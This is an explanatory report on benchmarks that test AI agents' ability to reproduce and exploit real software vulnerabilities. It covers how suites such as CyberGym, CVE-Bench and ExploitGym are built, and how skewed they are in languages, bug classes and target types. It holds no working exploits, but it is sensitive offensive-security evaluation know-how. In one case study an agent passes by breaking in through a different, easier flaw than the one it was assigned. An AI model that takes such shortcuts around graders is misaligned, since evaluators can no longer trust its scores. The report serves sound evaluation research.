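# Which languages, bug classes and kinds of software reproducible-CVE benchmarks cover, and what their scores show about offensive capability

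## What reproducible-CVE suites are and what skew means

A reproducible-CVE suite is a benchmark for attacking software. Its makers take vulnerabilities already reported in real programs, rebuild the vulnerable versions so that they run, and set an AI agent to attack them. The score is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds. AI developers also publish scores of this kind in system cards, the documents released with new models. Most evaluations of AI agents in cybersecurity measure some form of offence, according to *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for defenders.

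Two kinds of suite matter most here. The first collects memory bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not, from open-source C and C++ projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously tests with generated inputs. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 1,507 such tasks. The second takes flaws in open-source web applications from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and rebuilds them. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Illinois, has 40 tasks of this kind.

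### What a CVE record holds and what it lacks

CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, such as CVE-2024-4223. Software suppliers, open-source foundations, researchers and other authorised organisations write the records. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), a record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, identify the type of vulnerability, and include a prose description and at least one public reference. The rules do not require source code, build instructions or an input that triggers the flaw. The catalogue is therefore much broader than what a benchmark team can reproduce. It can even include flaws in services that run only on their suppliers' own servers, which outsiders could not rebuild.

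The rules recommend describing the type of vulnerability with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of weakness types. For instance, CWE-674 is uncontrolled recursion, where a program keeps calling itself until it fails. A record may have several CWE labels or none. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) gathered 234,982 CVE entries for *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, and about 29% had no CWE label.

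The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE and adds details to many of them, including severity scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores run from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or more counts as critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page warns that CVSS does not measure risk, so a critical score is no evidence that anyone has attacked the flaw. If a supplier publishes no details about a flaw, NVD analysts assume the worst case and score it 10.0. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, has added details to only some records since April 2026, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. It also no longer routinely scores a flaw that the submitting organisation has already scored, so a suite that selects CVEs by severity relies on scores from many different organisations.

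The larger problem for anyone building a suite is that public records describe a flaw but often don't include enough to reproduce it. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) write in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* that these records often omit the vulnerable code, the environment set-up, a working exploit and the steps for validating it. They explain that advisories exist to tell administrators what to update, and that people often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons.

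Dang and colleagues measured part of this gap by searching 13 public databases for proofs of concept (PoCs), which are inputs or scripts that show a flaw can be triggered. They found one for only 21.1% of CVE entries. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because fewer than a fifth of the PoC reports carried a CVE identifier to match on. Even when a report exists, it is often not enough to reproduce the vulnerability. Eight participants tried to reproduce 150 sampled vulnerabilities and succeeded with 42 directly from the PoC reports. Most failures were caused by incomplete reports or trouble setting up the environment. Combining several reports and using a language model raised the success rate to 78.7%.

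Someone has to supply the missing parts, which took 5 to 24 hours of a person's time per vulnerability for CVE-Bench. Automation has made this much cheaper. Ullah and colleagues' system of AI agents rebuilt 428 of 841 recent CVEs at an average of $2.77 each. The rest were left out, so the resulting collection is skewed toward CVEs that are easier for the system to rebuild.

The label "reproducible CVE" fits the web family better than the other family. CyberGym takes its tasks from OSS-Fuzz's own bug reports, and a bug doesn't need a CVE identifier to be included.

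### Containers and agents

Suites nearly always ship their vulnerable programs in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that the program behaves the same way on another machine. A web task may need separate containers for the application, its database and perhaps a supporting service.

Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on and have only their user space to themselves (Palo Alto Networks, *What Is a Host Operating System (OS)?*), which makes them lighter than complete virtual machines. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, hardware and permissions. User space is where ordinary programs run. A container can therefore hold a ten-year-old image library but not a ten-year-old kernel, so reproducing kernel flaws requires a different setup. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a later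 suite with the same lead author as CyberGym, includes 193 Linux kernel tasks and has to start a virtual machine for every connection to one of them.

The attacker in these tests is an agent, which is a language model connected to tools, usually a command line. The model picks a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model picks the next one. This repeats until the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit, such as the 100 rounds CyberGym allowed in its main experiments. A score therefore depends on the tools and the limit as well as the model.

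### One task from start to finish

One CyberGym task concerns GraphicsMagick, an open-source image-processing program. OSS-Fuzz had found an input that crashed it, and the developers had fixed the bug. To build the task, the benchmark team searched the project's history for the exact change that stopped the input from crashing the program. They kept the code from just before and just after that change and compiled both versions with sanitizers, which add checks that stop a program and report an error when it misuses memory.

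The team then had a language model rewrite the developers' note on the fix as a short description. For this task, the description is one sentence that names the function that reads a certain image format and the length check it lacked. The agent received this sentence, the vulnerable source code and a running copy of the vulnerable program, but not the crashing input.

In the run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent searched the source for the function, read the surrounding code and found a sample image in the project's test files. It then submitted a small malformed image, which did not crash the program. After it altered the file and resubmitted it, the program crashed, and a sanitizer detected a read past the end of a block of memory.

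Grading is automatic. The submitted file must crash the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. The second condition ties the crash to the bug in the description. Across all the experiments, 759 files made by agents failed this condition because they crashed both versions, either by triggering some other flaw or because the fix was incomplete.

How much the agent knows at the start changes the score a great deal. Wang and colleagues ran one agent, built on the 2025-era model GPT-4.1, with four amounts of help:

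| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable code only | 3.5% |
| Code and description | 9.4% |
| Code, description and the location of the crash | 13.1% |
| All of that, plus the fix and the fixed code | 17.1% |

Newer models score far higher, but the fivefold spread comes from one agent on one set of bugs. Other suites give the agent different amounts of information. CVE-Bench has a "one-day" setting, in which the agent reads the NVD's description of the flaw, and a "zero-day" setting, in which it does not. *ReproBench* (2026) gives the agent a CVE identifier and has it reproduce the vulnerability from scratch.

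### Triggering a bug and exploiting it

The malformed image in the GraphicsMagick task only crashes a program. An exploit goes further by using the flaw to achieve a security effect, such as running the attacker's code or reading protected data.

Exploiting a memory bug takes much more work than triggering it. The attacker has to work out how the program arranges its memory, turn a small error into reliable control, and get past mitigations, the standard defences that make bugs harder to exploit. ExploitGym starts where CyberGym stops, by giving the agent an input that already triggers the bug. The agent has to reach a secret value that only unauthorised code execution can reveal, and an AI judge reads its work to confirm that it used the intended flaw. For the userspace tasks, the team had to rebuild every program without sanitizers, which prevent further exploitation by halting the program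 at the first memory error. The best agent in May 2026, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of 898 tasks within two hours each, with standard defences switched off. Turning the defences on cut success rates substantially, though not to zero.

Most benchmarks don't test exploitation. Wang and colleagues compare ExploitGym with eleven earlier benchmarks, of which four test exploitation, and two of those four use artificial puzzles instead of real vulnerabilities. A high score on most of the other seven is evidence of skill at finding, triggering or repairing bugs, or at writing secure code.

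In web applications, an attacker who can trigger a flaw often needs to do little more to cause harm. CVE-2024-4223, one of the CVE-Bench tasks, is a missing permission check in a WordPress plugin that lets people who aren't logged in add, change or delete data, so triggering the flaw already does the damage. CVE-Bench therefore grades agents on the effects of their attacks. An agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight goals, which include knocking the site offline, reading a secret database table and logging in as the administrator.

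Because the grader checks only an attack's effect, an agent can pass without exploiting the flaw it was given. In one of Zhu and colleagues' case studies, an agent received a description of one flaw in a payroll program but got in through a different, easier flaw in the login form. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports that auditors also found validity problems in the original grader, which checked for one kind of database attack only by looking for a certain command in the database's logs. Version 2.0 included fixes, and version 2.1.0 replaced one of the goals, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

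### Skew and the reference population

People often call these suites skewed or unrepresentative. The word needs a second term, because a suite can only be unrepresentative of something. That something is the reference population: the set of vulnerabilities about which a score is supposed to be informative. It might be every CVE published last year, or the flaws that criminals used last year, or the flaws in one company's products. For any category of vulnerability,

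skew = share of the suite − share of the reference population.

A suite has skew only relative to a particular population of bugs. For example, a suite made up entirely of memory bugs has a skew of 66 percentage points against a population in which 34% of bugs are memory bugs, and no skew against a population that contains only memory bugs.

Whether a suite looks skewed can depend on the population it is compared with. Wang and colleagues defend CyberGym's focus on memory bugs by noting that these make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities in reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The focus looks reasonable by that comparison, but the kinds of software differ. The Google and Mozilla pages they cite concern web browsers, while the ExploitGym comparison lists CyberGym as covering userspace programs and no browsers.

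So it helps to keep three kinds of skew apart: in programming language, in bug class and in target type, meaning the kind of software under attack. They are separate measurements, but they tend to travel together. Take an invented population of 100 vulnerabilities:

| Target type | Language | Vulnerabilities | Of which memory bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | C | 30 | 24 |
| Web applications | PHP or Python | 50 | 0 |
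| Device firmware | C | 20 | 10 |

A team builds a suite from the library row alone, because libraries are easy to compile and run, and its tasks have the same mix of bugs as that row. This one choice raises the share of libraries from 30% to 100%, the share of C from 50% to 100%, and the share of memory bugs from 34% to 80%, although the team made no decision about memory bugs.

Correcting one skew does not correct the others. If a reader corrects for the surplus of C by applying the suite's results only to the 50% of the population written in C, the library tasks then also represent firmware, where only half the flaws are memory bugs and the attacker faces a device instead of a program on a server.

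Real collections show the same coupling. Ullah and colleagues compare their set of rebuilt CVEs with ARVO, the archive of OSS-Fuzz bugs that most of CyberGym comes from. The two cover almost the same number of software projects, 267 and 273, but the first spans 22 languages and 141 CWE types, while ARVO spans two languages and four CWE types. The number of projects in a collection is therefore weak evidence of its variety in other respects.

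If an agent solves 40% of the invented library suite and would do equally well on all 30 library flaws in the population, it would solve 12 of the 100 flaws. The other 70 are in web applications and firmware, which the suite never tested, so the agent's success rate on the whole population could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. How much readers can conclude from such a score about attacks in general depends on the evidence available to narrow that range.

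## Counting the languages, bug classes and software in a suite

A reader can tally a suite by recording the project, the language of the vulnerable code, the bug class and the kind of software for each task, then counting the tasks in each category. A score is an average over tasks, so a language or bug class affects the score in proportion to how many tasks it has.

Every column should add up to the number of tasks, and checking this does find errors. *CVE-Bench* (Peiran Wang, Xiaogeng Liu and Chaowei Xiao, 2025) describes 509 CVEs in four languages, but its counts by language add up to 499. It also reports 127 repaired JavaScript flaws as a success rate of 17.81%, which implies about 713 attempts on a set of 164 flaws. Repeated attempts at the same flaws might explain the second mismatch.

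A separate suite, presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, has the same name as the 40-task suite from Illinois. It tests whether agents can repair flaws rather than exploit them. Calling it "the NAACL suite" helps avoid confusing the two.

### The main suites side by side

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected memory bugs in C and C++ projects. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used 40 flaws for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild recent CVEs and turned 190 of them into a repair benchmark, LiveCVEBench.

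The fourth, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), comes from AISLE, a company that develops commercial AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It tests whether other AI models, reading the source code, can rediscover 95 CVEs that AISLE credits to its own system. The models don't have to crash or exploit the software, so HoF-Bench measures only detection.

| Suite | Tasks | Projects | Languages | Bug classes | Target types |
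|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 188 | C and C++ 1,504, Rust 2, Swift 1 | 28 crash types, mostly memory bugs | Userspace libraries and tools |
| SEC-bench | 200 | 29 | C and C++ | Memory bugs | Userspace libraries and tools |
| CVE-Bench (Illinois) | 40 | 26 | PHP 24, Python 8, six others in Rust, TypeScript and Java, C 2 | Mostly web flaws, one clear memory bug | Web applications, a few libraries and servers |
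| BountyBench | 120, from 40 flaws | 25 | Mostly Python, some JavaScript, a little C | 27 CWE types | AI tools, web software, libraries |
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | 153 | 14 languages | 74 CWE types | Open-source software that runs in Linux containers, 10% AI-related |
| HoF-Bench | 95 | 8 | C 45, PHP 26, JavaScript 24 | 39 CWE types | Network libraries and tools, a web server, web applications |
| NAACL suite | 509 | 120 | JavaScript 164, PHP 124, Python 124, Java 87 | More than 16 CWE types, led by cross-site scripting (103) | Web applications, frameworks, libraries |

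The cells for SEC-bench and for BountyBench's languages are less certain than the others. The SEC-bench figures come from a comparison by Wang and colleagues. BountyBench's languages are estimated from the 25 project owners whom Zhang and colleagues thank. Most are known for Python packages, many of them AI tools such as LangChain and vLLM. A few are known for JavaScript, and one is the project behind curl, a data-transfer program written in C.

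The suites fall into two groups by language, with little overlap. CyberGym and SEC-bench are almost entirely C and C++. The others lean towards PHP, Python and JavaScript, except HoF-Bench, which has a large share of both groups' languages. An agent's scores on CyberGym and the Illinois suite therefore cover almost entirely different languages.

### Classifying the 40 CVE-Bench tasks

Zhu and colleagues publish the application, severity score and type of attack for each of their 40 CVEs, but not the language. The new tally below lists each task under the main language of the part of the project that contains the flaw. These classifications are based on general knowledge of the projects, not line counts of each codebase.

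| Language | Tasks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 24 | WordPress or its plugins (11), Cacti (2), Dolibarr (2), Froxlor, PrestaShop, SuiteCRM, SeaCMS, Lylme Spage, and four small programs for stock, medicine orders, billing and payroll |
| Python | 8 | LoLLMs (3), llama-cpp-python, Lightning AI, ChuanhuChatGPT, D-Tale, Ebookmeta |
| Rust | 3 | Spin, Stalwart, PWAsForFirefox |
| TypeScript | 2 | Lobe Chat, Jan |
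| C | 2 | Zabbix, Fluent Bit |
| Java | 1 | Genie |

So PHP accounts for 60% of the tasks, Python for 20% and everything else for 20%.

A few entries could be counted under a different language. Zabbix, a monitoring system, has a server written in C and a web interface written in PHP. Its flaw is in the server, so it counts here as C, but classifying it by its web interface would bring the PHP total to 25 tasks. PWAsForFirefox combines a Rust program with a JavaScript browser extension. Moving any one of these entries changes a language's share by only 2.5 percentage points, so the broad result would stay the same.

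Bug classes are harder to count. Only the Fluent Bit task is clearly a memory bug. For all 40 tasks, the published list gives the effect of the attack that the team reproduced, not the type of flaw:

| Effect of the reproduced attack | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Creating a file on the server | 9 |
| Reading the database | 9 |
| Knocking the site offline | 7 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 6 |
| Making the server send a forbidden request | 4 |
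| Changing the database | 2 |
| Reading files | 2 |
| Logging in as the administrator | 1 |

These effects do not correspond to bug classes. The seven tasks that take a site offline include a memory bug in Fluent Bit and two flaws in WordPress plugins, which are written in PHP. One flaw can have several effects, and the team had to choose one for its reference exploit.

The "web application" label covers several kinds of software. Zhu and colleagues count 12 tasks in content management, 7 in AI applications, 6 in business software, 3 in libraries or packages and 1 in a mail server. Ebookmeta, for example, is a Python library for reading e-book metadata. Such targets have no ordinary website for an agent to explore, so the team adds basic instructions for using them.

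### Tasks, projects and distinct flaws

The share of PHP in CVE-Bench depends on whether WordPress and all its plugins count as one project. If they do, the suite has 26 projects, which matches the figure in Wang and colleagues' comparison. If each of the 11 WordPress entries counts as a separate product, the total is 36.

| Counting rule | PHP | Python | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks | 60% | 20% | 20% |
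| 26 projects, WordPress as one | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| 36 projects, each plugin separate | 61% | 17% | 22% |

The plugins can reasonably be counted as separate projects or as one. Different developers write them, and a mistake in one is not evidence of a mistake in another. However, they all run inside WordPress and use the same database layout and login system. An agent that knows WordPress well has an advantage on all 11 tasks, so the tasks provide less independent evidence than tasks from 11 unrelated programs would.

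The size of BountyBench depends on what is counted. For each of its 40 vulnerabilities, Zhang and colleagues built one task to detect it, one to exploit it and one to repair it, for a total of 120. Only 40 of those tasks require an exploit of a specified flaw. They count 25 systems, while Wang and colleagues list the same suite with 31 projects. Comparing the variety of two suites is therefore fair only if both were counted by the same rule.

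Two CVE numbers can also describe very similar flaws. CVE-Bench includes two consecutively numbered CVEs in Dolibarr, a business-management program. They have the same publication date and severity score, and the reference exploit for each reads the database. In a count of CVEs, they are two pieces of evidence. For CyberGym, Wang and colleagues removed some duplicates by excluding bugs that shared a fix and comparing records of where programs crashed.

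Their suite still draws heavily on a few projects. It averages eight tasks per project, compared with 1.2 for LiveCVEBench. The ten projects with the most tasks supply 566, or 37.6% of the total, and 103 of those come from GNU Binutils, a set of tools for handling compiled programs. Another 51 projects have one task each, so together they count about half as much toward the score as Binutils.

This also affects claims about how important the software is. Wang and colleagues point out that the projects in their benchmark are popular on GitHub. The most popular, OpenCV, has more than 80,000 stars but provides only one task. Binutils has 593 stars, although its developers host the project elsewhere and stars are a poor measure of how many people rely on it.

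Some uses of a score may still be valid when a suite is concentrated. When Wang and colleagues resampled CyberGym's tasks to balance projects and crash types, their conclusions stayed the same. That supports using CyberGym to compare models, but it doesn't show what an agent's success rate would be on software outside the suite.

### Crash types and CWE labels

CyberGym's bug classes are crash types, which describe the error that the sanitizer reported. The three most common types make up 60% of the tasks: reads past the end of a block of heap memory (30.4%), uses of memory that the program never set to a value (19.0%), and reads from invalid "wild" addresses (10.8%).

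Grouping all 28 types by what the program was doing gives a more useful picture:

| What the sanitizer reported | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An invalid read | 882 | 58.5% |
| An invalid write | 218 | 14.5% |
| Other errors, mostly use of unset memory | 407 | 27.0% |

A bad write is often more useful for taking control of a program than a bad read, because it can change data the program depends on. A bad read is more likely to leak information or crash the program. The table doesn't show how many bugs an attacker could exploit, though, because the sanitizer stops the program at the first error, and a bug recorded as a read might have caused a write had the program continued. Wang and colleagues warn that crash types may not reflect the root cause.

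Counts of crash types also cannot be compared with counts of CWE types. Sanitizers distinguish heap, stack and global memory, so the same programming mistake can appear as several crash types. CyberGym lists 28 crash types, but 1,368 of its 1,507 tasks come from the ARVO archive, where Ullah and colleagues count only four CWE types. Those four could therefore cover most of CyberGym's bugs.

CWE also makes counting difficult because it is a hierarchy, and people label flaws at different levels of it. The NAACL suite lists 12 cases of SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database query, and 10 of command injection, in which it changes a system command. It also has 12 cases labelled "injection", the broader category that contains both. A reader could count these 34 flaws as one type or three.

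In the NAACL suite, 38 flaws (7%) have a label that doesn't name a type of bug. Of these, 28 are labelled "insufficient information" and 10 are labelled "other". Wang, Liu and Xiao include both labels in their published list of 16 types.

### Projects in several languages

Language labels, like bug classes, depend on the rule used to assign them. Wang and colleagues give each CyberGym project one primary language and label curl, OpenSSL and GnuTLS as C++, while Simecek and colleagues label all three as C. CyberGym's labels put 228 tasks in C and 1,276 in C++, but this split is too unreliable to use. Counting C and C++ together solves the problem, because their memory rules are similar enough to allow the same kinds of memory bug.

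A project's name can also be misleading about which language a task covers. CyberGym has 22 tasks from the PHP project, 42 from mruby and 3 from CPython. These tasks concern the interpreters, which run PHP, Ruby and Python code but are written mainly in C. None of them tests whether an agent can attack an application written in PHP, Ruby or Python.

CPython is also in the NAACL suite, which has no category for C. This may not be a mistake, because CPython includes a large library of Python code as well as the interpreter. The language of the changed file would be a better label than the language of the project, but suites rarely publish it.

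Software projects often mix languages. In the pool of 554 CVEs from which Luo and colleagues developed LiveCVEBench, 46.9% involved more than one language. A web application, for example, may use PHP on the server, JavaScript in the browser and shell scripts for installation. Luo and colleagues count shell as a language in their results, so a figure such as "14 languages" can include some used mainly to support code written in others.

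A project list alone also doesn't show what kinds of software a suite tests, and it can wrongly suggest that the suite covers operating systems or browsers. Fluent Bit is in CVE-Bench as a web application that an agent attacks over the network, and in CyberGym as a program that reads input files. CyberGym also has 29 tasks from SerenityOS, an operating system, but they test parts of it as userspace programs. The NAACL suite includes qutebrowser, a web browser, but its own code is Python and it relies on a separate engine to display pages.

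### How language and bug class go together

A programming language makes some bugs easy to write and others almost impossible. C lets a program calculate a memory address and write to it without checking whether the address is valid. PHP and Python normally manage memory themselves, so programs written in them rarely write to an invalid address. But developers use them to build websites with logins and databases, where they can forget a permission check or put a visitor's text straight into a database query.

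HoF-Bench has only 95 CVEs, but they are enough to show that bug classes vary with the language and kind of software. Simecek and colleagues report that its memory bugs and denial-of-service flaws are concentrated in C, SQL injection in PHP, and failures of authorisation and access control in the web applications. The only broad class that spans all three languages is flaws in authentication or authorisation (how a program checks who users are and what they may do), which accounts for 37 of the CVEs.

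The other 58 CVEs belong to classes missing from at least one of the three languages, so a low score on the C CVEs among them might reflect the language, the type of bug or the size of the codebase. Within the one class that all three languages share, the ten models found JavaScript flaws more often than C flaws, which suggests that bug class doesn't fully explain the difference in scores.

Of the eight projects in HoF-Bench, only WeKan, a task-board application, is mainly JavaScript, so all 24 JavaScript cases appear to come from it. The benchmark's JavaScript results are therefore results for one application. The C cases come from OpenSSL, curl, GnuTLS and the Apache web server, which are all infrastructure for networks or encryption.

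Even the ranking of bug classes depends on this mix. The most frequent CWE labels in HoF-Bench are cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people view (9 cases); SQL injection (8); incorrect authorisation (8); and improper access control (7). A typical C bug, the use of an empty memory address, comes fifth with 6. C is the largest language in HoF-Bench, with 47% of the cases, but its flaws are spread over more labels, so the top of the list makes HoF-Bench look like a web suite.

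### What long lists hide

Counting the types in a suite gives a type with one task the same weight as a type with hundreds. Seventeen of CyberGym's 28 crash types together have only 114 tasks, less than 8% of the suite. Removing them would cut the number of crash types by more than half but barely change the score.

Ecologists have a measure for the same problem with species, the inverse Simpson index, or effective number of types. If *p* is the share of tasks in each type, then

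effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of all the *p*² values).

Ten types of equal size give 10. If one type has 91% of the tasks and nine others have 1% each, the answer is about 1.2. Applied to the published counts and to the CVE-Bench tally above, the formula gives:

| Suite and what is counted | Number listed | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, projects | 188 | 46 |
| CyberGym, crash types | 28 | 6.3 |
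| CyberGym, languages (C and C++ combined) | 3 | 1.0 |
| CVE-Bench (Illinois), projects | 26 | 10 |
| CVE-Bench (Illinois), languages | 6 | 2.4 |
| HoF-Bench, languages | 3 | 2.8 |
| NAACL suite, languages | 4 | 3.8 |

By this measure, HoF-Bench has slightly more language variety than CVE-Bench, despite having half as many languages. CyberGym has effectively one language, but its 46 effective projects are more than any other suite in this table could have, except the NAACL suite.

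The index treats every pair of types as equally different. A heap read and a stack read count as two types, just as a heap read and a missing permission check would. CyberGym's 6.3 effective crash types are nearly all memory bugs, so the figure overstates the range of skills the suite tests.

A more even list can also result from a deliberate choice. PHP was the most common language in Luo and colleagues' candidate pool, mainly because so many recent CVEs concern WordPress plugins. When selecting the pool, the team prioritized a standard list of 25 dangerous weaknesses and limited how many CVEs could come from any one project or CWE type. These limits give rare types a better chance of inclusion, but they also mean the shares in LiveCVEBench don't show how common each type is among published CVEs.

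A suite can include a bug type but have too few tasks to measure how well agents handle it. LiveCVEBench has 190 tasks and 74 CWE types, an average of 2.6 tasks per type. With two tasks, an agent's success rate on a type can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. CVE-Bench has only one clear memory bug. An agent that fails it could still score 97.5%, and solving it would show almost nothing about the agent's ability to attack programs written in C.

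## Why suites built from fuzzing hold C and C++ memory bugs

All but three of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from C and C++ projects, mainly because of how Google's OSS-Fuzz service finds and records bugs. The service produces almost everything a benchmark team needs, but mostly for memory bugs that a single input triggers every time.

### One bug from crash to fix

OSS-Fuzz tests projects such as ImageMagick, an open-source image-processing program. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) explains that a project joining the service must have a public code repository. Its developers must also supply build files and write fuzz targets, small programs that feed generated input to part of the project.

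OSS-Fuzz compiles the project with sanitizers and runs huge numbers of inputs through the fuzz targets. When an input crashes the program, the service saves the input and files a crash report. The report stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug. Every day, the service runs the saved input on the newest version of the program and marks the bug as fixed once the input no longer causes a crash.

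The daily check narrows the fix down to a range of commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) traces one ImageMagick bug that the developers fixed within a day. OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix at a commit that only updated the change log, so the real fix was among 14 commits that altered 83 files. Re-running the input at the middle commit shows which half contains the fix. If the program still crashes, the fix came later; otherwise, it came at that commit or earlier. Repeatedly halving the range finds one fix among 14 commits in about four builds.

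By this point, every part of a benchmark task exists:

| What a task needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A way to build the program | Files the developers wrote for OSS-Fuzz |
| An input that triggers the bug | The fuzzer |
| A vulnerable and a fixed version | The search through the commits |
| An automatic judge | The sanitizer |

Reproduction is slow without these parts. Mei and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Mu and colleagues spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 reported vulnerabilities by hand, or about ten hours each.

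### How ARVO made the reports reusable

However, old code often no longer compiles, because the libraries it depends on have changed or the addresses it downloads them from have disappeared. ImageMagick alone relies on 15 components. ARVO is both a dataset of rebuilt OSS-Fuzz bugs and the software that rebuilds them. The software restores each component to the version in use at the time of the bug and redirects broken downloads.

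Mei and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly chosen bugs. OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced 37 of them and ARVO reproduced 81. The gap was widest for programs with many components:

| Components in the program | Bugs tested | Reproduced by OSS-Fuzz's tool | Reproduced by ARVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 27 | 41 |
| 2–4 | 29 | 10 | 19 |
| 5 or more | 24 | 0 | 21 |

A suite built with the older tool would therefore have heavily over-represented self-contained programs. ARVO removes much of that skew, although very large programs are still harder to include. LibreOffice, for example, takes several hours to compile, and finding a fix requires many builds. For this reason, Mei and colleagues had not finished processing every bug.

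*ARVO* (Mei, Singaria and colleagues, 2024) described an archive of 5,001 bugs in 273 projects, which has since grown to 6,138 bugs in 311 projects. Each candidate bug had three labels in the OSS-Fuzz tracker, which marked the crash as likely to matter for security, reproducible every time, and confirmed to have stopped. Only 221 of the 6,138 bugs (3.6%) are linked to a CVE identifier, so a score on them is weak evidence about published CVEs, even those in C and C++ software.

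The 2024 paper justifies its choice of C and C++ by their wide use and the harm their bugs can do. The 2026 paper narrows the scope to memory bugs that crash a program when it reads a particular input, and adds that the method could extend to other languages.

The requirement that a bug cause a crash is harder to remove than the restriction to C and C++. Mei and colleagues also tried their method on reports from syzbot, a service that fuzzes the Linux kernel. Of 100 reports whose code was still available in the main kernel history, 78 produced the expected crash. Another 20 ran without crashing, typically because the bug was a race condition, which appears only when two operations overlap in a particular way. The trial shows that the method works with another source of reports, but it doesn't show that it works with another language, because the kernel is also written in C.

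### CyberGym's filters

Wang and colleagues took 1,368 of CyberGym's tasks from ARVO and collected 139 newer ones directly from OSS-Fuzz. If they started with the 5,001 bugs in ARVO's first version, only about 27% reached the benchmark.

The first filter checks the commit message, the developers' note on the fix. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reject messages that didn't describe the bug or its location, or that covered several fixes. "Fix illegal memory access" fails, for instance, but would pass if it named the function and the missing check. This favours bugs that were fixed one at a time and projects whose developers write careful commit messages.

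This filter probably removed more bugs than the others. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar filter removed about half of the candidates for that later benchmark.

The filter also affects what a score means. Agents in the main test receive a description based on this message, so they all start with a reasonably useful hint. The suite leaves out vaguely described bugs, which would be harder to reproduce for an attacker who had only the developers' note.

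Two of the researchers checked the filter by reviewing 150 bugs it had kept and 150 it had rejected. Six of the kept bugs lacked enough information, and ten of the rejected ones would have been usable. So GPT-4.1 applied the rule fairly accurately, but the audit didn't test whether agents would do worse on the bugs the rule excludes.

Next, the team re-ran each saved input and kept the bug only if the input passed the same crash test applied to agents' files. This favours bugs that depend on the contents of one file over bugs that depend on timing or on a long exchange between two machines.

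Finally, the team removed duplicates, which are common in fuzzing because several fuzz targets can reach the same bug. Removing them favours variety by keeping such a bug from counting several times. In the current ARVO, Mei and colleagues set aside 1,550 entries as duplicates, mostly because one fix had resolved several crashes.

This filtering barely changed how concentrated the collection is in a few projects. The ten largest projects supply 35.7% of ARVO's bugs and 37.6% of CyberGym's tasks, so the concentration seems to come from OSS-Fuzz.

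### Flaws that cause no crash

A fuzzer needs a way to detect when an input has caused a fault. Sanitizers detect memory faults, and they can do so whatever the program is for. Reading the 101st byte of a 100-byte buffer, for example, is always an error.

Many other flaws break no general rule of this kind. Suppose a file server written in C doesn't check whether a visitor owns the file they ask for. It reads the file into a large enough block of memory and sends it. Every memory operation is valid, so detecting the flaw requires knowing who should be allowed to read the file. OSS-Fuzz could trigger this flaw repeatedly without recording it.

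Injection flaws also don't set off sanitizers. If an attacker's text changes the meaning of a database query, the program has still handled valid text in a valid way. Shi and colleagues list logic errors, concurrency bugs and web security flaws, along with injection, among the classes that sanitizers don't detect.

A suite made up entirely of memory bugs leaves out many flaws even in C and C++ programs. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Imtiaz and Williams in which about 40% of the vulnerabilities detected in C and C++ projects involved memory. Compared with that sample, such a suite would overrepresent memory bugs by about 60 percentage points, even before counting other languages.

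In the same analysis, memory bugs had an average severity score of 9.3 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for other bugs, which is a reason to concentrate on memory bugs. They can therefore be a minority of all flaws and still dominate lists of the most severe ones, such as the lists Wang and colleagues cite to defend their choice.

### Memory-safe languages in OSS-Fuzz

OSS-Fuzz accepted only C and C++ projects when it launched in 2016. It added support for Go and Rust in 2019 and for Python in December 2020, according to Code Intelligence, a company that sells fuzzing software. Like Java, these three languages prevent most invalid memory accesses.

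Shirai and colleagues counted 61,444 resolved bugs in the 559 OSS-Fuzz projects that had at least ten:

| Main language | Projects | Bugs | Bugs per project | Crashes that recur reliably, median project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | 179 | about 90% |
| C | 78 | 5,364 | 69 | about 85% |
| Go | 74 | 3,180 | 43 | about 50% |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | 35 | about 85% |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | 76 | 98.8% |
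| Python | 41 | 769 | 19 | about 85% |

Go, Java, Rust and Python together have 217 projects, or 39% of the total, but only 8,952 bugs, or 15%. If these languages also accounted for 15% of CyberGym's tasks, it would have about 220 such tasks. It has two in Rust, both from the program wasmtime. It also has one task in Swift, which Shirai and colleagues left out because it had too few projects.

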